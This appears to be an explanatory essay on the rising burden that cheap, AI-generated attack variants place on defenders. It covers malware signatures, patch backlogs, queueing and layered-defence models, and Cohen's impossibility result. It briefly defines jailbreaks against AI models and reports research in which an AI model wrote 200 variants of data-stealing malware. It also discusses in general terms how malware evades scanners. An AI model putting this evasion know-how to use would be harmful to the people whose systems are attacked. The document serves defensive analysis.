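# The cumulative burden on defenders when attack variants are cheap

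## How one-at-a-time defence works and where its costs fall

Many defences work by recognising attacks that have happened before. An antivirus company finds a new malicious file and adds a description of it to its scanner. An email provider writes a rule against the latest spam campaign, a software maker corrects a reported flaw, and an AI company adjusts its filters after a user gets forbidden help from its model. Attackers then alter the attack until the defence no longer matches it, and the defender starts again. With each round, the defender spends more staff time, the people who receive alerts and updates have more to attend to, and legitimate users suffer more damage. AI models that write text and code now produce many such alterations for very little money, so defenders who answer attacks one at a time may no longer be able to keep up.

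### The response cycle

Wordfence, a security company that protects websites built on the publishing software WordPress, has described its version of this cycle. Its staff clean hacked websites for customers and keep the malicious files they find. An analyst first scans each new file with all the company's existing signatures, which are patterns of bytes or code that a scanner uses to recognise known malware (malicious software). If none matches, specialists check again for duplicates and write a new signature by hand. They test it against several versions of PHP, the programming language of WordPress, then group it with a few other new signatures and run the batch on clean machines that each carry more than 3,000 popular plugins and themes. Any alarm on those machines is a false positive, meaning a legitimate item that a defence treats as an attack. A senior tester then repeats the check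 and confirms that each signature catches the malware it was written for. Paying customers get the batch immediately and everyone else gets it thirty days later. The new signature can protect other sites, but it comes too late to prevent the infection on the site where the file was first found, which Wordfence has to clean.

Signatures need maintenance after release. Users of ClamAV, a free scanner maintained by the security group Cisco Talos, report missed malware through one web form and wrongly flagged harmless files through another. ClamAV's signature set dates from 2002 and had since "grown without bound" (ClamAV, 2025). It cost more and more to distribute, and some servers no longer had the resources to scan with it. The team therefore began to retire old signatures, judging each by how often it had matched anything in the team's data feeds over a long period. ClamAV reported that by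 December 2025 the main database had shrunk from 163 to about 85 megabytes and the daily one from 62 to about 22. The team has promised to restore a retired signature if attackers use the old malware again, so someone must still watch for its return.

A worm is a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. Godog, a worm that Cisco Talos uses as a teaching example, disables three antivirus tools and then tries to reach the first 8,000 contacts in the victim's Outlook address book. An attacker could change it to disable only one of the tools, and it would still spread. The changed worm is a *variant*, a form of the attack that keeps its purpose but may escape a defence built for earlier forms. In ClamAV's older signature format, an analyst had to write one signature for the copy that disables Kaspersky's product, another for the copy that disables Antiviral Toolkit Pro, and so on.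 Each signature is a *per-variant countermeasure*, a defence that someone builds against a particular variant after seeing it. The *coverage* of a countermeasure is the number of variants it stops, which here is one. A later format lets the analyst combine conditions, so that a single signature can match any of the three tools together with the spreading routine, which raises coverage. This works because the spreading routine is an *invariant*, a feature that all variants of the attack share, either because the attack needs it or because whatever generates the variants leaves it unchanged.

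Signatures that cover more malware can also flag more harmless software. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues report in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* that the antivirus company Symantec saw more than a million distinct malware samples in 2008, more than in all previous years together. Most signatures in scanners of the time were hashes, fingerprints computed from a whole file, and a hash typically covers one file. Symantec's list therefore grew as fast as the malware, and the company had to send updates to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day. A short run of bytes from inside the program can match many files of the same family, but it can also appear in harmless software. Shorter strings covered more malware but caused more false positives. Symantec's limit for false positives was 0.1%, and after testing, the researchers settled on strings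 of 48 bytes.

### Labour, fatigue and collateral harm

The most visible burden is labour that grows with the number of variants. Wordfence's team had to write a large number of new rules for one piece of malware, which plants links to Japanese spam sites, because it came in so many variants. The biggest companies receive far more malware than a team could handle this way. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 malicious files detected per day in 2025, 7% more than a year earlier, and CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026) gives 522,000 for 2026. Automatic methods must handle nearly all of these files, so the counts are a better measure of what arrives than of the hours people spend on it. Those hours are still considerable. Griffin and colleagues wrote that engineers at Symantec were so short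 of time that the quality of their signatures suffered, and that testing a set against harmless software took several hours, with a full retest after every correction. Work that has arrived but has not yet been done forms a *backlog*.

*Fatigue* is the decline in attention or compliance that follows repeated alerts, patches or warnings. Wordfence counts it among the main reasons to avoid false positives, because a false alarm wastes the user's time and makes the user less responsive to later true alarms. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, fatigue makes existing countermeasures less effective, because a correct alert can't help if nobody reads it, whereas labour is the work each new countermeasure requires.

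*Collateral harm* is damage that a countermeasure does to the people or systems it protects. A small case is a false positive that blocks a harmless program. A larger one may have occurred in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. The outages came during a rush to install patches, which are software changes that remove flaws, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) relays press reports suggesting that the rush was breaking things. The causal link is unconfirmed but plausible, because testing keeps collateral harm down and is the easiest step to shorten when a backlog grows. Wordfence takes on the work of testing with 3,000 plugins per machine to spare its users this harm.

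### Three ways in which a defender meets something new

A new malware file, a new software flaw and a new drug-resistant infection all require defenders to find another response because the existing one doesn't work. They arise through different processes, which can be called rewriting, discovery and selection respectively. These processes differ in whether the supply of new cases can run out.

Rewriting means changing the form of an attack that already works. Malware authors, spammers and people who write jailbreaks all do this. Jailbreaks are prompts that lead an AI model to give help it is meant to refuse. Attackers can keep rewriting indefinitely because there are countless ways to phrase a request or write a program. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how cheap rewriting has become. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial AI model, write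 200 working versions of a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them out of the victim's computer. Half the time the model received only a description of the task, and half the time it also received a history of its earlier versions and an instruction to depart from them. Each tested version cost an average of $0.41 with the description alone and $0.73 with the history and instruction added.

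One signature caught all of these versions, though a defender writing a separate signature for each would have lost badly, given how many there were and how little each cost. The researchers' pipeline built the program from four modules, and the file names and function headers that the modules use to call one another stayed the same in every version, however much the code inside the modules changed. This is partly because the experiment fixed those names and headers in advance. Hortea and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove them by asking the model for the whole program in a single piece. An attacker who notices a feature that stayed constant only because the generator happened not to change it can remove it, but it is harder to remove something the attack needs, such as the step in which a program that steals files sends them somewhere.

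Software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use, and discovery reveals ones that already exist. Those that enter the public catalogue receive a CVE number. In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, added a networking feature containing a flaw that let an attacker crash the machine remotely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw. The researchers ran a thousand searches of the OpenBSD code for a total of under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

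Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can in principle find and fix all the flaws in their software, because those flaws already exist. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that a software maker does not yet know about. Version 148 of Mozilla's browser, Firefox, fixed 22 security bugs after a search with an earlier model, and version 150 fixed 271 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. "The defects are finite," the company concludes. New code brings new flaws, however, and Mozilla concedes in a footnote that code written with AI may outgrow what people can understand, in which case bugs could grow more complex as fast as the ability to find them improves.

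A patch can also be a per-variant countermeasure, if it blocks one exploit but leaves the underlying weakness open. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and one vulnerability may allow several. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) shows this in contests between AI agents that attack and AI agents that repair. After the original exploit had stopped working, at least one other tested exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. The attacker also won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, in one reviewed case after reading the repair. These rounds belong to continuing sessions, so they are not 117 separate trials.

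Selection can happen without an attacker, as it does in bacteria. Bacteria vary by mutation and by exchanging genes. An antibiotic kills the susceptible ones, and those that happen to survive multiply in the space left. *Selection pressure* is the advantage that a countermeasure gives to the forms that survive it. Because of this pressure, how much and how widely people use an antibiotic helps determine how soon it stops working.

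### What AI makes cheaper

Rewriting and discovery consist largely of reading and writing code or text, which AI models do well. Just as important, a computer can often check the result without human help. Hortea and colleagues paired the model that wrote malware with a second one that wrote tests for it, and sent failures back for correction until the program worked. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, so they could tell from a crash that a bug was real. When both the attempt and the check take little effort, an attacker or researcher can try many times and keep what works.

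A language model does not directly change how fast resistance spreads through selection. That speed depends on how quickly bacteria divide, how they pass between hosts and how many people and animals receive the drug. If a person used AI to design a resistant strain on purpose, that would count as rewriting rather than selection, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

Defenders can use the same tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicted that AI would make fixes easier to build and test, review code before release, and rule out catalogued vulnerabilities that do not affect a particular installation. Mozilla's experience supports this for a company that controls its own code. Elsewhere, vulnerabilities have been found faster than maintainers have fixed them. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1%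 of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. One reason was that professional reviewers checked the most severe reports by hand before passing them on, to avoid overloading maintainers.

According to press reports that Hendrix and Faler collected, the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of danger, because it includes flaws that defenders found first and repaired, but it is a much better measure of defenders' work, because every organisation that runs the affected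 software has to decide what to do about each flaw.

### When one countermeasure is enough

The evidence therefore needs to show when easily produced variants add to the defender's work and when one countermeasure still covers them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this formally. In each round, testing or attack exposes some weaknesses, and the defender repairs them before the next round. If there are *N* possible attacks, and each open one has at least a probability ε of being exposed in any round, the defender is certain to close them all, in at most *N*/ε rounds on average. If the set of attacks keeps growing, the defender still eventually covers any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack may be open, and an attacker needs only one.

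The number of rounds a defender needs depends heavily on how many attacks each repair stops. If each round exposes one attack at random and each repair stops only that attack, the expected number of rounds needed to stop all *N* attacks is *N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*). The total is so high because the last few open attacks take a long time to come up. If the attacks instead fall into *m* families of equal size, and one repair closes a whole family, the same formula applies with *m* in place of *N*. For 1,000 attacks, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average when repairing them one at a time, but only about 29 if they fall into ten families. The defender needs an additional repair only when a new variant falls outside the existing families, so another thousand variants within those ten would require no extra repairs.

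These results hold only if repairs work and stay in place. In the contests between AI agents, some repairs failed against the next exploit, and ClamAV deliberately gave up some old protection because keeping all of it had become too expensive. The results also depend on how attacks are grouped into families. Hortea and colleagues' 200 programs formed one family for a scanner that checked the joints between modules, but would have been 200 separate attacks for one that fingerprinted whole files.

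Speed is the remaining factor. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats vulnerabilities as a queue in which patching competes with exploitation. With 2.5 patches per unit of time and no AI on either side, attackers achieve 2.06 exploits per unit of time, and the expected attack surface, or stock of openings, is 42% on the model's scale. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the attack surface stays at 42%, but exploits also quadruple, to 8.24. If AI speeds up only the attackers by the same factor, the surface grows to 81% and exploits reach 13.23, more than six times the original rate. The inputs are illustrative, and whether a real defender faces anything like the attacker-only case depends on the resources needed to mount an attack and to respond to it.

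## Estimating what a variant costs each side

As a rough estimate, an attacker who makes *N* variants at a cost of *a* each pays *N* × *a*. If each countermeasure costs *d* and covers *k* variants, the defender needs *N* ÷ *k* countermeasures and pays (*N* ÷ *k*) × *d*, plus the upkeep of everything already deployed.

The following figures are illustrative. An attacker makes 10,000 variants at $0.50 each, which is close to what Hortea and colleagues paid for AI-written malware. One defender has a $60-an-hour analyst spend 15 minutes on each variant. Another writes ten broader rules at $600 each, and each rule covers 1,000 variants.

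| | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's variants | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Countermeasures covering one variant | 10,000 | $15 | $150,000 |
| Rules covering 1,000 variants | 10 | $600 | $6,000 |

A rule costs forty times as much as a single-variant countermeasure, but the defender needs only a thousandth as many rules. The two sides spend the same amount when *k* = *d* ÷ *a*, where *k* is the number of variants each countermeasure covers, *d* is the cost of a countermeasure, and *a* is the cost of a variant. A $15 countermeasure would therefore have to cover 30 variants, and a $600 rule would have to cover 1,200. If AI reduced the cost of a variant to a tenth of the current cost, these numbers would rise to 300 and 12,000.

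Upkeep widens the gap over time. Suppose distributing and retesting a countermeasure costs $5 a year, and the attacker returns each year with 10,000 new variants. The first ten rules cost $50 a year to maintain, while the first 10,000 single-variant countermeasures cost $50,000. After three years, the defender has 30,000 single-variant countermeasures, and maintaining them costs $150,000 a year, as much as writing the next 10,000. ClamAV's maintainers avoided a cost of this kind by retiring old signatures.

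A defender can reasonably spend more than the attacker if the spending prevents a larger loss. The attacker's decision depends on whether attempts are profitable. If a successful attack is worth *b* and the defender blocks a share *p* of attempts, each attempt brings in *b* × (1 − *p*) on average and costs *a*. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses this to show that attacks lose money on average once *p* exceeds 1 − *a* ÷ *b*. If success is worth $100, the defender has to block more than 90% of attempts when each costs $10, and more than 99.5% when each costs $0.50. This threshold applies to attackers who want money, but a government that wants a particular secret may continue at a loss.

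Attackers can also pursue new targets when each attempt takes less expertise and time. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, argues in *Offense at Scale* that many organisations have depended on "attacker scarcity". A software firm with 50 employees faced little risk of an expert intrusion because the few people capable of one had more valuable targets. If AI reduces the expertise and time required, such a firm may have to defend itself against attacks it could previously ignore. It would then have to pay for reviewing alerts and investigating incidents across all the attempts, including those that fail.

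### How a backlog forms

A defender may run out of working hours before running out of money. Suppose a team can handle 100 items a day and receives 120. Its backlog grows by 20 items a day and reaches 7,300 after a year. If the team works in order of arrival, a new item then waits 73 days. Even if arrivals dropped to 90 a day at that point, the team would need another two years to clear the backlog.

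Delays rise steeply even before arrivals reach capacity, because work arrives irregularly. Unfinished work from a busy morning carries over to the afternoon, and a team can't make up for this by using quiet mornings to handle items that haven't arrived yet. In the simplest queueing model, where both arrivals and handling times are random, the average time from an item's arrival to its completion is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) working days, with capacity and arrivals counted per day. For a team that can handle 100 items in an eight-hour day, the average is about 10 minutes at 50 arrivals a day, 48 minutes at 90 and a full working day at 99. Countermeasures that each cover more arrivals therefore save time as well as money. If each one dealt with 1.5 arrivals on average, 120 arrivals a day would become 80 jobs, and the average time would be 24 minutes.

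Overload appears to be normal in at least some large software projects. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) examined 2,000 issues from the Apache Software Foundation's projects and 2,000 bugs from the core of Mozilla's software. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all the Mozilla bugs entered queues where work arrived at least as fast as people completed it. Issues in these queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in queues where the team kept up. When two overloaded Apache queues began to drain, resolution times fell by 90 to 116 days relative to comparison queues, though factors other than workload may have contributed. The records are better evidence of overload than of risk, because they include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and maintainers may leave minor bugs open for years without much danger.

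Stucke also found that backlogs roughly followed Little's law, which says that the number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. A defender can therefore estimate the average delay from the number of open items and the arrival rate. If 3,000 items are open and 50 arrive each day, the average item stays open for 60 days, provided the backlog is fairly steady. But the average can be far from typical. At Apache, the mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median because a small number of issues stayed open for so long.

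Whether an overload passes depends on where the work comes from. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation whose software contains a pool of undiscovered flaws. Faster discovery causes a surge of work that subsides as the pool empties, but new code and configuration changes keep refilling it. In the long run, the backlog stays under control only if the organisation can repair actionable flaws faster, on average, than they arrive. In this model, overload also makes triage (sorting reports by urgency) less accurate, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Rewritten attacks don't come from a pool that empties this way, so a surge of them may not subside.

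Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) presents a more reassuring equation, in which the number of exploitable flaws settles at the number arriving each day divided by the fraction of open flaws repaired each day. If 120 flaws arrive each day and defenders repair 1% of the open ones, the number settles at 12,000. But staying at that level requires 120 repairs a day, which the team with a capacity of 100 can't do. The equation assumes that repairs increase with the backlog, so it is too optimistic for a team already working at its limit.

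### Why a few more layers could be enough

Defenders can avoid much of this work if the same defences stop many different attacks. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models attempts that must each get through several defences in a row. If there are *L* independent layers and each lets through a fraction *q* of attempts, an attempt passes all of them with probability *q*ᴸ, so the expected number of breaches from *N* attempts is *N* × *q*ᴸ.

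With a million attempts and six layers that each stop 90%, the defender should expect one breach. Ten million attempts would cause ten, but a seventh layer that stops 90% would bring the number back to one. Each further tenfold increase in attacks requires only one more such layer. The defender could instead offset the first tenfold increase by improving each of the six layers from 90% to about 93%.

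The result holds for weak layers too, though the defender needs more of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of any breach in five attempts at 0.1%. By the same formula, about 27 such layers would keep it at 0.1% for five million attempts. Lohn (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a version for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security.

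The number of layers grows slowly because each layer must have very high coverage, which means stopping a large share of variants that nobody has seen before. A signature for a single variant doesn't do that, so a defender who adds 10,000 such signatures to a scanner still has one layer.

Lohn assumes that attempts are independent, so each gives the attacker another chance. A traditional worm is easier to defend against because it repeats the same technique, so a target that withstands one copy will usually withstand them all. The defender benefits when layers are also independent, but real layers often share weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of stolen administrator credentials, which can disable several defences at once. If one attempt in 10,000 used credentials that open all six layers in the example above, a million attempts would cause about 100 breaches instead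 of one, and a seventh layer that accepted the same credentials wouldn't help.

Attackers who learn weaken the defence much more. In the extreme case that Lohn considers, each layer stops the attacker's first attempt, but the attacker can always defeat it afterwards. Getting through *L* layers then takes only 2*L* attempts, or 40 for twenty layers. If the attacker finds each weakness by trial and error but never loses it once found, the average number of failed attempts is *L* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*, where *q* is the share of attempts that each layer lets through. With two layers that each let through 2% of attempts, this attacker would fail 98 times on average, while an attacker who learned nothing would need about 2,500 attempts.

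Layers can still work against learning attackers if the defender notices them in time. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the probability that any attacker gets through undetected is below 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate reduces that probability to around one in a hundred million. If the defender detected only 1% of attempts, the same formula would give each attacker about a 6% chance of getting through, and with 100,000 attackers a breach would be almost certain. Attackers who practise on a private copy of the defender's software run no risk of detection while they do so.

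The example also leaves the defender with a lot of work. Nearly all of the 100,000 attackers trigger a detection, and Lohn assumes that the defender then resets passwords, writes detection rules and patches software to repair everything the attacker broke. If each detection counted as one item, the team that handles 100 items a day would need about 1,000 days. Lohn leaves out the possibility that one repair stops several attackers, so the true number could be much lower. But unless each repair stops many attackers or repairs happen automatically, the defender could avoid a breach and still build up an enormous backlog.

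### When attackers choose the route

The Cloud Security Alliance applies the same multiplication to an organisation that an attacker can enter by any of many routes. The attacker has to defeat every layer on just one of them. If a route has three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting through. With 100 such routes, the chance of getting through at least one is 9.5%. A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce this to about 1%, but the defender would have to install it on all 100 routes.

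The routes are rarely equally well defended. In one of the Alliance's examples, an attacker who targets a company's production database directly has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, while one who steals a developer's stored credentials has a 0.045% chance. Another layer around the database would barely reduce the company's overall risk. The Alliance therefore recommends removing routes, for example by preventing office computers from connecting to production systems. It describes its figures as plausible values from practitioners' experience, not measurements, so a particular company can't use them to determine how many layers it needs. They do show that the work of adding a layer depends on how many places need it.

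*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) finds that defenders can limit the disadvantage of having many points of entry by sharing information among them. Its model compares how much an additional unit of AI investment helps each side. If a defender divides a fixed capacity for analysing warnings among ten points of entry and learns nothing at one that helps at another, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times as high as with a single point. If half the information carries over, it is only about 1.8 times as high, and if all of it does, the additional points make no difference. Sharing raises coverage because a warning at one point improves detection at all the others. The model leaves out the cost of sharing, which could be substantial when the information has to cross between companies.

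In Bono's model, attackers also study the defences in place and learn to weaken them. The fraction *q* that a layer lets through therefore rises as attackers invest, and they gain more from investing when the defender has deployed more. The attacker's response changes how much a defender should spend. An influential 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb treats the threat as fixed and implies that a defender should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) allows the attacker to respond and finds that optimal spending is generally well above what the Gordon–Loeb model predicts.

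### When to act before an attack

Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that it can be rational for a defender to leave some known weaknesses open at first and spend more after seeing which ones attackers use. In their model, the iterated weakest link, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can block each one with a separate defence. The attacker always uses the cheapest threat still open, if it is profitable, but the defender can only guess which one that is. Each attack therefore gives the defender information about where to spend next.

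At moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose all defences in advance does best by installing twelve, while one who can add more later starts with nine. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the first, but earns a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2%. When uncertainty is high, the first defender installs nothing, while the second starts with seven defences and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

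After British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and making more purchases where no card was present. The banks then began giving customers card readers that check PINs for online transactions.

Cheap variants make it less attractive for a defender to wait for attacks to reveal the weak points. In Böhme and Moore's numerical example, the cheapest of 25 possible attacks costs the attacker $15,000, and each subsequent one costs $1,000 more. Only eleven are profitable, so a defender who knows these costs exactly can stop all attacks with eleven defences. If AI reduced the cost of every attack by $10,000, 21 would be profitable, and a defender who waited might have to suffer and respond to many more attacks before the attacker gave up. Waiting also makes sense only if the defender can survive those attacks.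 In the example, each one costs the defender $25,000, and the asset is worth $1 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* what happens if both sides invest more. They model software with a fixed number of flaws, *F*. If the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender independently finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*F* − *D*) ÷ *F* flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides find equally many. When each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. This rises to 25 when each finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when both find them all. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

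The model depends on a limited supply of flaws and assumes that no new ones appear during the period. If developers add flaws faster than defenders find them, the later phase may never arrive. Similar tools on both sides would help the defender, because both sides would tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer known only to the attacker. With layered defenses, by contrast, shared weaknesses help the attacker.

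*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that the result helps only companies that invest in defence. The formula also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender has patched only 50, the attacker can expect 45 usable flaws instead of 9.

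## Choosing what a detector should recognise: the case of malware

The burden that easily produced variants place on a defender depends largely on coverage, which depends on which feature of an attack a detector looks for. A malware scanner can look for an exact file, a run of bytes inside it, a pattern shared by a whole family of files, the code that a program unpacks in memory, or what the program does to the computer. The further down this list a defender goes, the more an attacker has to change to escape detection, but the scanner usually needs more computing time, produces more false positives, or both.

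In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco drew a similar ordering as a diagram, the Pyramid of Pain. It ranks the clues defenders use by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. File hashes are at the bottom, and Bianco rates them trivial to change. Above them are internet addresses (easy), domain names (simple), the traces an attack leaves on networks and machines (annoying) and the attacker's tools (challenging). At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures, or the attacker's way of working (tough). The pyramid leaves out the burden on defenders, which also rises towards the top.

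### Hashes and byte signatures

Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so an attacker can avoid a match by altering anything in the file, including parts that never run. Hashes cause almost no false positives, because two different files practically never share one. A harmless program is at risk only if someone adds it to the list of known malware by mistake. Checking a file takes very little computation, but the list becomes very large. SHA-256, a common type of hash, takes up 32 bytes, so at half a million new malicious files a day the list would grow by 5.8 gigabytes a year, about 70 times the size of ClamAV's main database after its clean-up. Antivirus companies can keep such a list on their own servers and have scanners query it.

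Hashes still work against attackers who don't vary their files. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe program that turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. The file was the same everywhere, so one hash matched every copy.

To escape a byte signature, an attacker has to change the bytes it contains, which means finding them or changing most of the file. A scanner can search for many thousands of byte strings in one pass, so scanning time depends mainly on the length of the file. A run of 48 bytes, the length that Griffin and colleagues chose, will hardly ever occur twice by coincidence. False positives arise mostly because programmers reuse code. A piece of malware and a harmless program may contain the same published library, and a signature taken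 from that library will match both.

A generic signature describes what the members of a malware family have in common and allows for gaps and alternatives. The later ClamAV format, for example, could match several forms of the Godog worm. To evade a generic signature, the attacker has to change the common part. But the analyst needs several samples to identify that part, the scanner takes longer to check the conditions, and looser conditions match more harmless software.

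### Polymorphism and emulation

Hashes, byte signatures and most generic signatures belong to static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Virus writers began to defeat this method in the late 1980s. The Cascade virus encrypted most of its code and began with a short routine that decrypted the rest. The encrypted part differed from copy to copy, but the decryption routine stayed the same, so scanners could look for the routine. Around 1990 Mark Washburn wrote a demonstration virus, 1260, that also varied the decryption routine by reordering its instructions and adding ones that did nothing. This left no useful string of bytes common to all copies. 1260 was the first widely known example of *polymorphic malware*, which changes its appearance from copy to copy while doing the same thing.

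Two years later a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other authors could attach to their viruses to make them polymorphic without knowing how to write polymorphic code themselves.

Antivirus companies responded with emulation, in which the scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, waits for it to decrypt itself and then searches the simulated memory. The decrypted virus was the same in every copy, so one signature could detect them all, however much the decryption routine varied. To evade detection, an attacker had to change the underlying code or stop it from appearing during emulation.

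Emulation causes few additional false positives because the scanner is still matching specific code. But it is slow because software has to imitate the processor one instruction at a time. A scanner on someone's computer can spend only a short time on each file, so malware that does nothing suspicious in that time may go undetected. Some malware also checks whether it is running in an emulator.

Some programmers then wrote metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own working code for each new copy, so that even the decrypted program differs. This took great skill. Simile, a metamorphic virus from 2002, had about 14,000 lines of assembly code, and roughly 90% of them did the rewriting. Scanners could reduce different versions of the code to a standard form before comparing them, or ignore the code and monitor what the program did.

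### Behaviour

Behavioural detection observes a program while it runs, either on the user's computer or in a sandbox, an isolated machine set up for testing. FunkSec, a ransomware family that several research groups believe its developers wrote partly with AI, shows how one behaviour can expose several versions of a program. Unit 42 found seven versions on customers' computers, all compiled between 1 and 6 January 2025. Each had a different hash, but they used similar methods. They disabled Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, deleted Windows' backup copies of files, and replaced the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. Palo Alto Networks' software raised an alert for every version that ran.

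To avoid this kind of detection, an attacker has to find another way to stop victims from restoring their files, which is much harder than recompiling a program. But harmless programs and administrators do many of the same things. Backup software reads thousands of files, encrypts them and sends them elsewhere, and administrators sometimes turn off security tools. Detectors therefore usually wait for several suspicious actions together, and by then the malware may have done some damage.

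Even a low false positive rate matters because nearly all software is harmless. Suppose a company's computers run 100,000 different programs in a month, of which 20 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious programs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones raises 19 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. To reduce the false alarms to 10, the company would need a detector that wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless programs.

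Behavioural analysis also takes far more computation. If a sandbox needs five minutes per file, 500,000 files a day would keep about 1,740 sandboxes running around the clock. If hashes and signatures first settle 99% of the files, about 17 sandboxes would be enough. Two surveys that Hortea and colleagues cite broadly agree that static analysis is efficient but fragile when attackers disguise their code, while running the code is more robust but takes a lot of resources at scale.

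Products therefore combine methods. The fake recipe program carried a valid digital signature from a registered company, which initially made static checks less likely to flag it. But it looked more suspicious because the customers' machines had hardly any other software from that company and the file's contents looked almost random, as compressed or encrypted code does. The file then went to a sandbox, whose verdict led to the block. The customers' computers had to keep the program from running until that verdict arrived.

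### What Cohen's proof rules out

No combination of these methods can recognise every virus without error. Fred Cohen proved this in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, first presented in 1984. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose someone has a detector that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Someone else can then write a program that contains this detector and applies it to itself:

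- If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is one.

The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right. Cohen used the same kind of argument to show that no program can always decide whether one virus is an altered form of another, which is the general problem of recognising variants. Most malware today doesn't copy itself into other programs, but a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies the same limit for any such question about what a program will eventually do.

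In 2000 David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed that there are even individual viruses that no program can detect perfectly. They added that these results had little immediate effect on virus detection in practice.

This is because the proofs concern a detector that must never be wrong and must always finish. A defender can give up one of these requirements. An organisation that allows only programs on an approved list will stop every unknown virus, but it will also block unknown harmless programs. A scanner can miss some viruses and still stop most attacks. A sandbox can establish whether a program infects another file in its first five minutes under particular conditions by running it for that long under those conditions. A defender choosing a practical detector has to consider how often it will make mistakes and how much it will cost to run, and Cohen's result doesn't cover either.

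The program in the proof resembles a real threat in one respect, since it consults the detector before it acts. An attacker with a copy of the defender's scanner can test each version of an attack against it and release one that it doesn't flag. Hortea and colleagues point out that this also applies to detectors built on AI models, if attackers can use the same models.

### Why samples far outnumber families

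Antivirus companies count samples, meaning distinct files, and the counts were rising long before AI could write malware. Kaspersky reported an average of 70,000 new malicious files a day in 2011, 315,000 in 2013, 342,000 in 2019 and 400,000 in 2022. Its figure for 2026 is 522,000. AV-TEST, a German testing institute, has reported more than 450,000 a day, including unwanted programs that are not strictly malicious.

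Kaspersky's daily count of new malicious files more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2013 but rose by only about 30% between 2022 and 2026, when capable language models became widely available. If attackers have used AI to produce huge numbers of new files, the count barely reflects it. The count isn't conclusive, though, because it includes only files that Kaspersky detects and depends on how the company collects and counts them.

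There are far fewer malware families than files. Malpedia, a catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists a few thousand. At 522,000 new files a day, or about 190 million a year, each family would average tens of thousands of new files a year even if every one in the catalogue were still active.

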